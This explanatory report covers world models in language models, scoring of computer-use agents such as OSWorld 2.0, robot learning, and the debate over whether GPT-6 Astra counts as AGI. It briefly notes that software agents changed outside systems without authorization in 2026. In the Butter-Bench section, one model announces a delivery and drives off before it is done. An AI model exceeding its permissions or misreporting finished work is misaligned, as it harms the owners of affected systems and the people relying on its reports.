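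They also intervened on individual neurons, each of which outputs a single number. In the smallest model, they fixed the value of a neuron that tracked dates, and this alone changed the decade the model gave for a famous song, film and book. When they switched off a neuron that tracked location, the model got worse at completing sentences such as a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

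So these models represent some geography and use at least part of it. But representing Etna's location is different from predicting what lava will do to a road, and Gurnee and Tegmark accept that such a map is only part of a model of cause and effect.

### Good directions from a bad map

A model can make excellent predictions without accurately representing what it predicts. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. The program would seem to understand the game almost perfectly if it were judged by how often its moves are legal.

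Researchers trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, whose street network has 4,580 intersections. The models almost always produced a possible turn and usually found the shortest route between two points. Probes suggested that the models also tracked the taxi's location.

Vafa and colleagues then ran two stricter tests. They checked whether the models allowed the same onward journeys after two routes to the same intersection, and different onward journeys after two routes to different intersections. The models did badly on both. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. These errors affected navigation, which broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

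Some of this may come from the training data. A driver who has only followed the shortest routes has never had to recover from a wrong turn. But ordinary text might mislead a model in the same way, since people mostly write about what usually happens.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later reached a similar result for Othello. They trained models on moves and then taught them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The models had learned as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

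This fits well with Li and colleagues' results, because they checked their intervention's effect only on legal moves. The models' picture of the board may still have been useful. In the same study, a model already trained on moves learned to judge which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an identical model without that training.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known test in 2025 concerned planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict orbits by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to many other things:

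F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, and r is the distance between them.

The researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of coordinates. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on 1% of the true forces on the planets in our own solar system. If the model had learned something like Newton's law, it should then have predicted the other forces accurately, but its predictions were poor. To find out what law its predictions followed instead, they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions.

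The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The task was possible, since a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led the software to the correct law every time.

A smaller test used three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which had certainly been trained on text about Newton. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times, along with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. The prompt described the planet and its sun but didn't identify the numbers as forces. Most of the results were poor. A physicist might have noticed that multiplying each number by the squared distance gives the same result. All three models could have stated Newton's law of gravitation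 if asked, so this looks more like a failure to recognise when the law applies. The test covered only five solar systems.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a more mundane reason for the specially trained model's failure. The model treated each coordinate as a choice among 7,000 separate labels, so it started with no information that label 3,000 was next to label 3,001. Even after training on 20 billion of these labels, it represented space poorly. In smaller experiments, doubling the number of possible labels per coordinate made the representation about two and a half times worse, while doubling the training data made it only a little over twice as good.

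Liu and colleagues instead gave their models coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random error during training to keep small prediction mistakes from building up. They also varied how many past positions a model could see. The table gives R² for probes for the force on the planet and the shape of its ellipse.

| Past positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
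| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the model could use many past positions, it fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did. Limiting it to two positions made this impossible, and it instead computed something much closer to Newton's force. The model with more positions predicted orbits better, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to small errors. Training a model to predict as accurately as possible can therefore favour the less general solution.

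This is a good explanation of the original failure, but it doesn't completely answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not test whether their model could use the force to learn a new task. Their simulated suns also all had the same mass, so their model never had to learn how force depends on mass.

Neither study supports the idea that models fail because they lack a body. The models learned from exact positions, which are more precise than telescope measurements, and the remedies were a better number format and a shorter memory. If training a model to predict what comes next can teach it to predict orbits without learning gravity, the same training might teach a model to predict video without learning mechanics. Systems such as V-JEPA 2 therefore may not discover the laws of motion just by watching.

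### What blind people know about appearance

Comparing models with people gives more direct evidence about the effect of missing senses. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of several thousand words with human ratings. A participant in this kind of study might rate from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience thunder through hearing. The models agreed with people less on sensory and motor features than on other features, such as a word's emotional tone. Visual training brought models closer to people on visual features.

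Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see the study as a way to distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses and movements. If a system trained only on text matches people on one feature of a word but not on another, text probably doesn't contain enough information about the second.

However, *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that a later study substantially improved models' ratings by training them further on some of the human ratings, without any sensory input. Either the models already had much of the knowledge but couldn't express it on the rating scale, or they could learn it from a small amount of extra data. Models with visual training also often differ from text-only models in size and training text, so visual training may not explain all of their advantage.

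People who are blind from birth can learn a lot about how things look. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked blind and sighted people to compare animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed about everything except colour. This is surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have heard the most about it. The researchers concluded that blind people often infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

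In a 2021 study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Bedny's group found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but understood how colour works just as well. For example, both groups thought two bananas were more likely to be the same colour than two cars.

Colour is the fairest comparison between blind people and a text-only model, because blind people can learn about shape and size by touch but can't detect colour with any other sense. A blind person can evidently learn from conversation why stop signs are all the same colour. Never having seen red therefore doesn't seem enough to make a language model's knowledge of colour empty, unless blind people's knowledge of it is empty too.

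The comparison doesn't show that the model learns in the same way as a blind person. A blind person hears far less language than a model reads, and may use an understanding of objects and causes gained through other senses. A language model seems better at recalling that bananas are yellow, which it has read many times, but may be worse at working out what would happen to the colour of something new.

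### Physical and spatial tests of current models

Most leading models of 2026 have trained on pictures as well as text, but in most published tests they still aren't good at physical and spatial reasoning. This suggests that a lack of sight isn't the main problem.

*SpatialWorld* (2026) tests multimodal models on tasks in 3D environments, where they choose each action from what they see. GPT-5 completed the most physical tasks, at 14.4%, followed by the open model Qwen 3.5 at 12.2%. Success rates were somewhat higher on digital tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 39.0%. The later GPT-5.4 completed only 6.6% of the physical tasks, so general progress in language models may not carry over to physical tasks. The study appeared in June and doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra.

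*SpatiaLab* (2026) describes typical mistakes that models make when answering questions about pictures. They misjudge which of two objects is nearer, fail to work out what one object hides, and lose track of whose left and right they are using. They can make these mistakes even when they describe the same pictures well. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) reports that models also do worse than people at predicting how objects move.

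Reasoning in words doesn't reliably help models answer spatial questions. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested models on 13 sets of such questions and found that they were less accurate when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Small open models trained for visual reasoning were generally no better than the model they were built from. One of them, ViGoRL-7B-Spatial, scored 86% on questions about depth and distance in single pictures. It scored 39% on MindCube, which requires imagining a space from a few views of it, and 26% on a set of questions that combine several pictures, where guessing among the four answers would give 25%.

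This pattern suggests that the models are much better at recognising spatial arrangements than at working out the results of changing them. Written reasoning may worsen their performance because positions are hard to track in words. But these were small models, and the largest ones may do better.

Specialised training improves some physical judgements without producing a general ability. *HumanPhys* (2026) tests how well models measure things in videos of people. Models trained on 3D geometry beat leading general models at tracking how a person moved through a space, but scored close to the minimum at identifying where the person was looking and when they blinked.

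### A difference of degree or of kind

Training on text gives models a usable but patchy picture of what the text describes. The picture is most accurate where people write a lot or where the text determines every detail, as in the game Othello. Llama 2 located world cities far more accurately than schools in New York, and the larger models did better on every map. The gap between strong and weak areas looks like a difference of degree, since more text and larger models reduced the errors. But most of these successes concern fixed facts, such as where a city is. Models are less dependable when they must work out the effect of a change, such as a blocked street or a new view of a room.

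A text-only model can't point at a mule, so tests that ask it to do so can't settle whether its concepts differ in degree or in kind from those of a system with contact with the world. Tests should ask questions that a person could answer in words. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* sensibly proposes that if researchers can't measure any difference between the two systems' concepts, there is little reason to think that the contact matters for them.

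In a good experiment, researchers would train pairs of models of the same size on the same text, and give one model in each pair video or robot data as well. Both models would then answer written questions about unfamiliar situations, such as whether a wet towel hung over a half-open drawer will pull the drawer out. The researchers would repeat this with larger models and more text.

The results would suggest a difference in kind if the text-only models' scores levelled off well below the others' however much text they were trained on, but a few hundred hours of experience closed the gap. This evidence would be especially convincing if adding the same facts in writing didn't help. If the text-only models kept catching up, the difference would look more like one of degree.

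For colours, places and other things people often describe, current evidence leans towards a difference of degree, rather than kind, between learning from text and learning from contact with the world. The evidence is much less clear for predicting what objects will do, because multimodal models also do this badly, and a lack of images in training cannot explain their failure. Even if the difference is one of degree, contact with the world could still be necessary in practice, because closing the gap might take more text than people have ever written.

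## What happens when language models control computers and robots

A language model can explain how to file an expense claim or load a dishwasher. Doing either takes a long series of actions, and each action changes the situation the model faces when it chooses the next. Tests of models that operate computers and robots therefore show how far competence in language carries over to action.

### How a model clicks a button

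Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that "Claude outputs text only", but it also covers a test in which the model operates a desktop computer. The model does this by writing its actions as text. The harness, the software that connects the model to the computer, sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a click 412 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 230 from the top. The model gets a new screenshot after each action.

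OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, tests how well language models control a virtual machine, a simulated computer running a real operating system. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), each task starts from a saved desktop with the same files and windows open, and a script inspects the machine at the end. The grade depends on the computer's final state, so an agent can take any route to it.

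*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can choose the right button and still miss it by a few pixels. This problem is shrinking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well models locate items on the screen in professional software, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents now do very well on short computer tasks. The original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes each. In August, the top agent on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) completed 90.2% of a revised set.

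### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduced 108 much longer tasks in June. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim through an old reimbursement website. It has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank's website, and recover the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. A program plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

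The tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, which a grader checks against the final state of the computer. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, had a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. It had scored 83.5% on the short tasks.

In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. This was a partial score, which Business Standard did not mention when it repeated the figure. Opus 4.8's 20.6% is a strict score, so the two figures do not show that Astra is more than three times as good. An agent that attempts ten tasks with 27 checkpoints each and misses one checkpoint in every task would get a partial score of 96% and a strict score of zero.

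Even the two partial scores, 54.8% and 72.6%, are not directly comparable. The benchmark's creators ran the June test on all 108 tasks. OpenAI used an August release with changed tasks and grading, ran only the tasks that work without internet access, and reported Astra's best result across levels of reasoning effort.

The benchmark tracker Steel.dev lists both kinds of score for several other systems:

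| System | Who ran the test | Partial | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's creators | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline tasks only | 72.6% | Not given |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

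Astra might complete about 30% of the tasks in full, but this is only a guess based on the systems nearest to it. Scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks, grading and settings. Opus 5's strict score is 39.6% in Anthropic's own figures, which Vellum reproduces, and about eight points lower in Snorkel's run.

Speed is a smaller problem than completing the task. OpenAI estimates that Astra would take about 40 minutes per task, less than half the median time a person takes on the full set. An employer might still prefer the person, because checking a claim that is 73% right could take longer than filing it correctly.

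The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed instead of asking the user, and didn't check the result. Most of these errors are failures to keep track of a situation, which better visual perception wouldn't fix. The agents rarely failed because they couldn't click or write code. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. On the longest tasks, the strict score fell almost to zero while the partial score stayed high.

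Some of the tasks resemble physical action more closely, because the screen keeps changing between the agent's screenshot and its click. The agent then acts on an outdated picture, which is the problem Brooks expected slow planners to have in a real room.

Software agents changed outside systems without authorization in 2026, so a model that produces only text can have real effects.

### Turning a robot's movements into text

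Engineers can also write a robot's movements as text. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) described an early vision-language-action model from Google DeepMind that worked this way. The researchers took models already trained on images and text from the web and trained them further to output eight numbers when given a camera image and an instruction. One number indicates whether the task is finished, three set how far the robot's hand should move, three set how far it should turn, and the last sets how far the gripper should open.

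A language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so each possible movement needs a token. Brohan and colleagues divided the range of every movement into 256 steps and assigned a token to each step. If a hand could move up to 10 centimetres to either side, each step would cover about 0.8 millimetres, and a token near the middle would mean almost no movement. One of their models had no convenient tokens for numbers, so they reused its 256 least-used tokens. During robot tasks, the software allowed only movement tokens, so the model could not answer with a sentence.

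RT-2 was trained on a mixture of web data and demonstrations collected from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. RT-1, a much smaller model, was trained on the same robot data but not on the same web data. The two did about equally well on familiar tasks, but RT-2 succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms.

A large version trained without the web data did very badly, so size alone can't explain the advantage. RT-2 had learned things from the web data that the robot demonstrations never covered. For example, it could move an apple to the number 3 or choose a rock as an improvised hammer.

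However, RT-2 did not learn any new movements from the web. It could grasp and place new objects, but only using motions that were in its robot data. This is probably the clearest early answer to whether competence in language carries over to action, since knowledge of what to do carried over but the physical skill of doing it did not.

The largest version was also slow. It was too big to run on a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and produced only one to three actions a second.

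### What companies have demonstrated

Many companies now build robots on models with broad prior training. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), assessed what such robots could do by February. It relied mainly on videos, company reports and published results, and included no new trials. Companies choose the task, the room and the clip for their videos, so a good demonstration shows what a robot can do at least once.

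The strongest evidence on how robots perform in unfamiliar homes came from the company Physical Intelligence. It showed its model π0.5, trained on data from about 104 homes, putting away clothes and making beds in homes that were not in the training data. The model did almost as well as a comparison model trained in those homes, though it often needed more than one try. A later model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company reports a 95% success rate for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans.

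Physical Intelligence's robots did worse on a set of difficult tasks that included unlocking a door with a key, where they succeeded about 52% of the time. In the video, the robot turns the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had practised on that lock.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged cables into the front of a computer and unplugged them. A DeepMind robot laced shoes, taking about four times as long as a person, but the company did not show it lacing a different pair. Figure released an uncut hour of video of its humanoid robot sorting packages at roughly a quarter of a person's speed, and claims the robot was 95% accurate. Figure's robot can also load a dishwasher, add detergent and start the machine, but it leaves out small cutlery, and Figure has not shown it doing this in another kitchen.

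Work for paying customers tests a robot more strictly than a video does. A laundry business used DYNA Robotics' robots to fold more than 200,000 towels in three months for ten commercial clients, and 99% passed the quality check. Towels are nearly identical, though, unlike the items in a family's laundry.

Rivière and Denain concluded that robots could fold laundry and tidy a bedroom reasonably well in demonstrations, but that cooking simple meals and assembling IKEA furniture were still at an early stage. No robot had cleaned a whole kitchen after a meal.

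### Independent tests of robot models

Outside tests cover much simpler tasks than the company videos do. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* compares three of them. On RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of models on a real robot arm. Some teams signed up as volunteers but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, so the site now marks results based on few trials. RoboLab-120 runs in simulation. Nvidia staff carry out all the tests, and Nvidia's newest model is in first place. MolmoSpaces also runs in simulation and has a wider range of tasks, including some for robots that move around.

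No model leads on all three leaderboards. The older π0.5 is still second on RoboLab-120, which the review attributes partly to its tens of thousands of hours of real robot data. Most tasks on the first two consist of picking something up and putting it somewhere else, so these results don't test the claim that a robot can tidy a stranger's bedroom.

### Language models that direct a household robot

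Many robots divide the work between two models. A language model decides what to do next, and a vision-language-action model moves the arms and hands. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested only the language model's decisions. Their robot was a small wheeled platform with a camera and a laser sensor but no arms. The language model could drive it forward, turn it, take photographs, read a map, choose a destination and send messages. Ordinary navigation software mapped the building and avoided obstacles.

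The tasks were separate parts of delivering butter to someone in a building, followed by the whole delivery. Each model attempted each task five times. Three people also controlled the robot through a web page. They had the same tools as the models and did not know the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
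| Identify the bag containing butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient takes the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| **Average** | **40%** | **37%** | **30%** | **95%** |

People succeeded with the same robot, so poor hardware can't explain the gap. With so few attempts, the ranking of the models means little, but the difference between 40% and 95% is too large to dismiss as chance.

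Some failures were spatial. When the robot could travel only four metres at a time, the models kept choosing points on a straight line to the destination, even when a wall was in the way. Sharrock and colleagues think Claude's 60% on this task was luck, because repeated failed attempts carried the robot round the corner. On another task, Claude turned right 45 degrees, then left 90 degrees twice while looking for the packages, and gave up because it was lost.

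Other failures had little to do with spatial reasoning. One model, Grok 4, announced that the butter had arrived and drove the robot away six seconds later. When the recipient had left the room, no model noticed and asked where to go. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 similarly guessed instead of asking and skipped the final check. Fixing this weakness would make robots better at deliveries, but it would also improve office assistants that work only on a computer.

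Sharrock and colleagues also tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained further to reason about physical tasks. It averaged 27%, below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they concluded that such training does not improve this kind of practical intelligence. The comparison is weak because Google did not specify which Gemini model it started from. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 runs at a speed similar to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the training may have improved a model that was less capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro to begin with.

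These models all date from 2025. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and planned moves ahead in them, so it might plan routes much better than they do.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at draughts, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, since animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find it easy to pick up a cup because they inherit most of the abilities it requires, which engineers have to build from scratch.

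Much of the recent evidence fits this pattern. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. In the same year, Rivière and Denain found no robot that could clean a kitchen.

Navigation fits Moravec's reasoning less well. Animals could find their way around long before humans could turn a key, so navigation should be among the hardest skills to reproduce, yet robots already deliver food in several cities and inspect equipment underwater. Rivière and Denain offer a simpler explanation for the difference. A robot can be ten centimetres off course without any harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Robots also handle objects well when people control the surroundings. Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan picks up books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed.

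Tolerance for error and the variety of the surroundings therefore seem to predict a robot's success better than the evolutionary age of the skill. Moravec's paradox also extends to tasks that require no physical manipulation. In *OSWorld 2.0*, tasks that people found easy were often hard for agents. The part of Moravec's observation that still holds is that human effort is a poor guide to which tasks will be difficult for machines.

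### Why robots still lag behind people

Researchers commonly blame too little robot data or limited hardware and speed. A more fundamental possibility is that current models lack some kind of intelligence that people use to act. These explanations lead to different expectations about unfamiliar homes and new robot bodies:

| Explanation | In an unfamiliar home | With a new robot body |
|---|---|---|
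| Scarce robot data | Success rises steadily as training covers more homes | The robot starts badly but improves with practice, and needs less practice if training covered many bodies |
| Hardware and speed | The robot does about as well as in a familiar home | Better hands, sensors or processors help almost immediately |
| A missing kind of intelligence | The robot keeps failing in unusual situations, however many ordinary homes it has trained in | The robot can't work out what its new body can and can't do |

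Hardware limits what robots can do. The robot that turned a key could not feel the force on it, which matters for delicate work, and the best four-legged robots run for no more than two hours on a battery. Slowness matters less. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day. A robot that took two and a half times as long as a person would finish as much in a day as someone on an eight-hour shift.

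The best way to test whether hardware explains a robot's failure is to have a person control the same robot remotely. If the person succeeds where the software fails, the software is at fault, as it was in Butter-Bench. Hardware also can't explain why a robot would open one lock but not another of the same kind. Rivière and Denain consider getting robots to transfer skills between similar objects the main obstacle to making them useful, and few companies have demonstrated such transfer.

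Scarce data explains more of these results. After training in about 104 other homes, π0.5 came close to the performance of a model trained in the test homes, as we would expect if data were the limit. RT-2 learned to recognise new objects from abundant web data but learned no new movements, because its only data on movement came from robot demonstrations. Changes more demanding than a different room are still untested. Rivière and Denain point out that nobody has checked whether a kitchen robot can cope with a nearly full dishwasher, or with dried food instead of fresh.

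Evidence on whether models can adapt to new bodies is mixed. SkildAI trained a model on simulations of many kinds of robot, and the company's demonstrations show it adjusting to jammed motors and missing limbs. This suggests that current methods can adapt to a changed body, at least for movement. In Butter-Bench, however, a language model tried to drive its wheeled robot down stairs. It began avoiding stairs once the researchers told it that the robot had wheels, so it could use this fact but had not discovered it. A more complicated robot would have too many such facts for anyone to list.

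The data explanation and the missing-intelligence explanation also overlap. π0.5 had tens of thousands of hours of robot data, whereas a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so robot data is scarce compared with web text but not compared with a child's experience. The comparison is rough, partly because a child chooses what to try next, which a robot learning from recordings can't do. Still, if a robot needs more practice than a child and remains clumsier, more data might fix the clumsiness without making the robot a better learner. That would satisfy an employer, but the robot would still be less intelligent than the child under Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency.

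## One model judged by several definitions

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and people who had seen much the same test results soon disagreed about whether it was AGI. Some used different definitions. Others disagreed about what Astra could do, or about how much of the software around it to count.

### The claims and the verdicts

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch briefing, "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He thought people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. The Next Web (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then added, "I think we're there."

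This was Brockman's own opinion. Android Authority points out that OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, the technology writer Siegler recounts that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently been just as vague on a podcast, saying that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age.

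Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter, posting on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He had already said "I think we've achieved AGI" in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could build a company worth a billion dollars. Huang added that Fridman hadn't required the company to keep its value (Fortune, 2026). If AGI existed in March, it can't have arrived in September unless Huang had changed his definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither he nor Brockman specified a definition, test or threshold.

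OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Huang's post also called for bringing 400,000 more online, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, which is a good reason to check the claim but doesn't make it false.

Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He offered to eat his hat if nobody could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also rejected the claim because she thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by.

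The consultancy Forrester published a definition of AGI in August 2025. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building its own tools. Forrester expects AGI to come in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. A system at the first stage works within one domain under close supervision. It carries out related tasks over several days and detects gaps in its knowledge, but can't reliably fill them.

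Forrester thought Astra easily passed on building tools but barely passed on learning, because what it learns disappears at the end of each run. Forrester considered collaboration the weakest of the three. Astra can ask questions to clarify a goal, but it doesn't adapt to a colleague over months. Forrester still concluded that AGI had arrived.

Forrester's first stage doesn't meet Forrester's own definition. The definition requires a system to act autonomously across domains, but the first stage allows it to work in a single domain under supervision. A closely supervised program that only prepared tax returns might reach the first stage, though most researchers would call it narrow AI.

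People still disagreed in November. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. This implies he doesn't think Astra already qualifies. The business professor Ethan Mollick assessed a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. His standard for AGI was an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He called the model "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. If he is right, Astra probably doesn't meet his standard either, though the two models have different strengths.

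### Five definitions applied to Astra

Before Astra came out, Aguilera Briones made a similar comparison, testing the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of ability, psychological tests and learning did not, and a definition based on work would have needed evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so others might reach different results.

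In the table below, the verdict on learning new tasks comes from ARC Prize. The other four verdicts are inferences from published evidence.

| Definition | Bar | Evidence on Astra | Verdict | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Fully completed 42.6% of the tasks on one version of Agents' Last Exam | Probably not AGI (inference) | Whole jobs lasting months, work with colleagues and clients, most physical work |
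| Cognitive abilities | Match a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities | The latest published total, 57%, is for GPT-5 | Undecided, with long-term memory the likeliest failure (inference) | The full set of ten abilities |
| Learning new tasks | Learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Meaningful progress, but the test's creators do not claim it is AGI | Open-ended problems, learning that lasts, physical skills |
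| General intelligence without a body | Do almost all human cognitive tasks, with expert performance in several fields | Very high scores in mathematics and strong results in programming and science | AGI (inference) | Whether it fails at simple things that children can do |
| Competence in the physical world | Do ordinary physical tasks in unfamiliar places | OpenAI's main launch claims concern work on computers | Not shown (inference) | Controlling a robot in a stranger's home |

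These verdicts are compatible. Astra can be very capable at thinking by one standard while its ability to do a job remains unproven by another.

There is less evidence than there should be about how well Astra does economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of such work. OpenAI therefore launched the model without the most relevant evidence it could have offered, though the omission doesn't show that Astra did badly.

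The case for calling Astra AGI is strongest under the definition that Chen and his co-authors used in *Nature*, which doesn't require a body. They thought the leading models of early 2026 already met it, so by their standard Astra is AGI but did not begin the AGI era. By Forrester's reasoning, Claude Fable in the right harness would also be "competent AGI". On current evidence, Astra is not the first AGI under any of the five definitions.

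Evidence about the physical world comes mostly from other systems. An Anthropic mathematician announced a proof, written with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and Elon Musk then said that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun's reply to Musk on 22 November that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. LeCun added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

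Another user answered that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. This is a fair objection to the figure of 20 hours, and Chollet's definition of intelligence counts earlier experience for the same reason. But it doesn't answer the example of the eight-year-old, who has had even less experience and can do more with their hands than any robot. LeCun was arguing about superintelligence, not Astra, but his examples show that a mathematical result is far from being evidence of physical competence.

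### Disagreements about the definition, the evidence and the harness

Walsh and Forrester disagree about the definition of AGI, so another perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not bring their views closer. Both accept that the test measures something real, which Walsh describes as "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency". Forrester thinks Astra's ability to work out unfamiliar games is most of what the learning criterion requires, while Walsh considers it one of many parts of human intelligence.

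Walsh's standard may be too strict if he means it literally. A system that could do everything except solve one children's puzzle would meet a definition that requires *almost all* human cognitive abilities, but not one that requires *all* of them. His bet is more useful as a reminder that AI systems can fail where nobody expects them to.

OpenAI and Artificial Analysis disagree about the evidence. OpenAI claims that Astra has state-of-the-art performance on professional work, among other areas. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Astra below GPT-5.6 Sol on its version of GDPval and gave both models 61 on its general index. Both organisations think professional tasks are worth measuring, so they could settle this by running the same tests under the same conditions. Ranking below another model doesn't show that Astra is worse than human professionals, which is the comparison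 used in the Charter's definition.

Critics have also questioned figures that OpenAI changed around the launch. According to Live Science, a draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published page gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both figures, for different levels of reasoning effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the higher one. It is harder to explain why OpenAI cut Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then changed it back.

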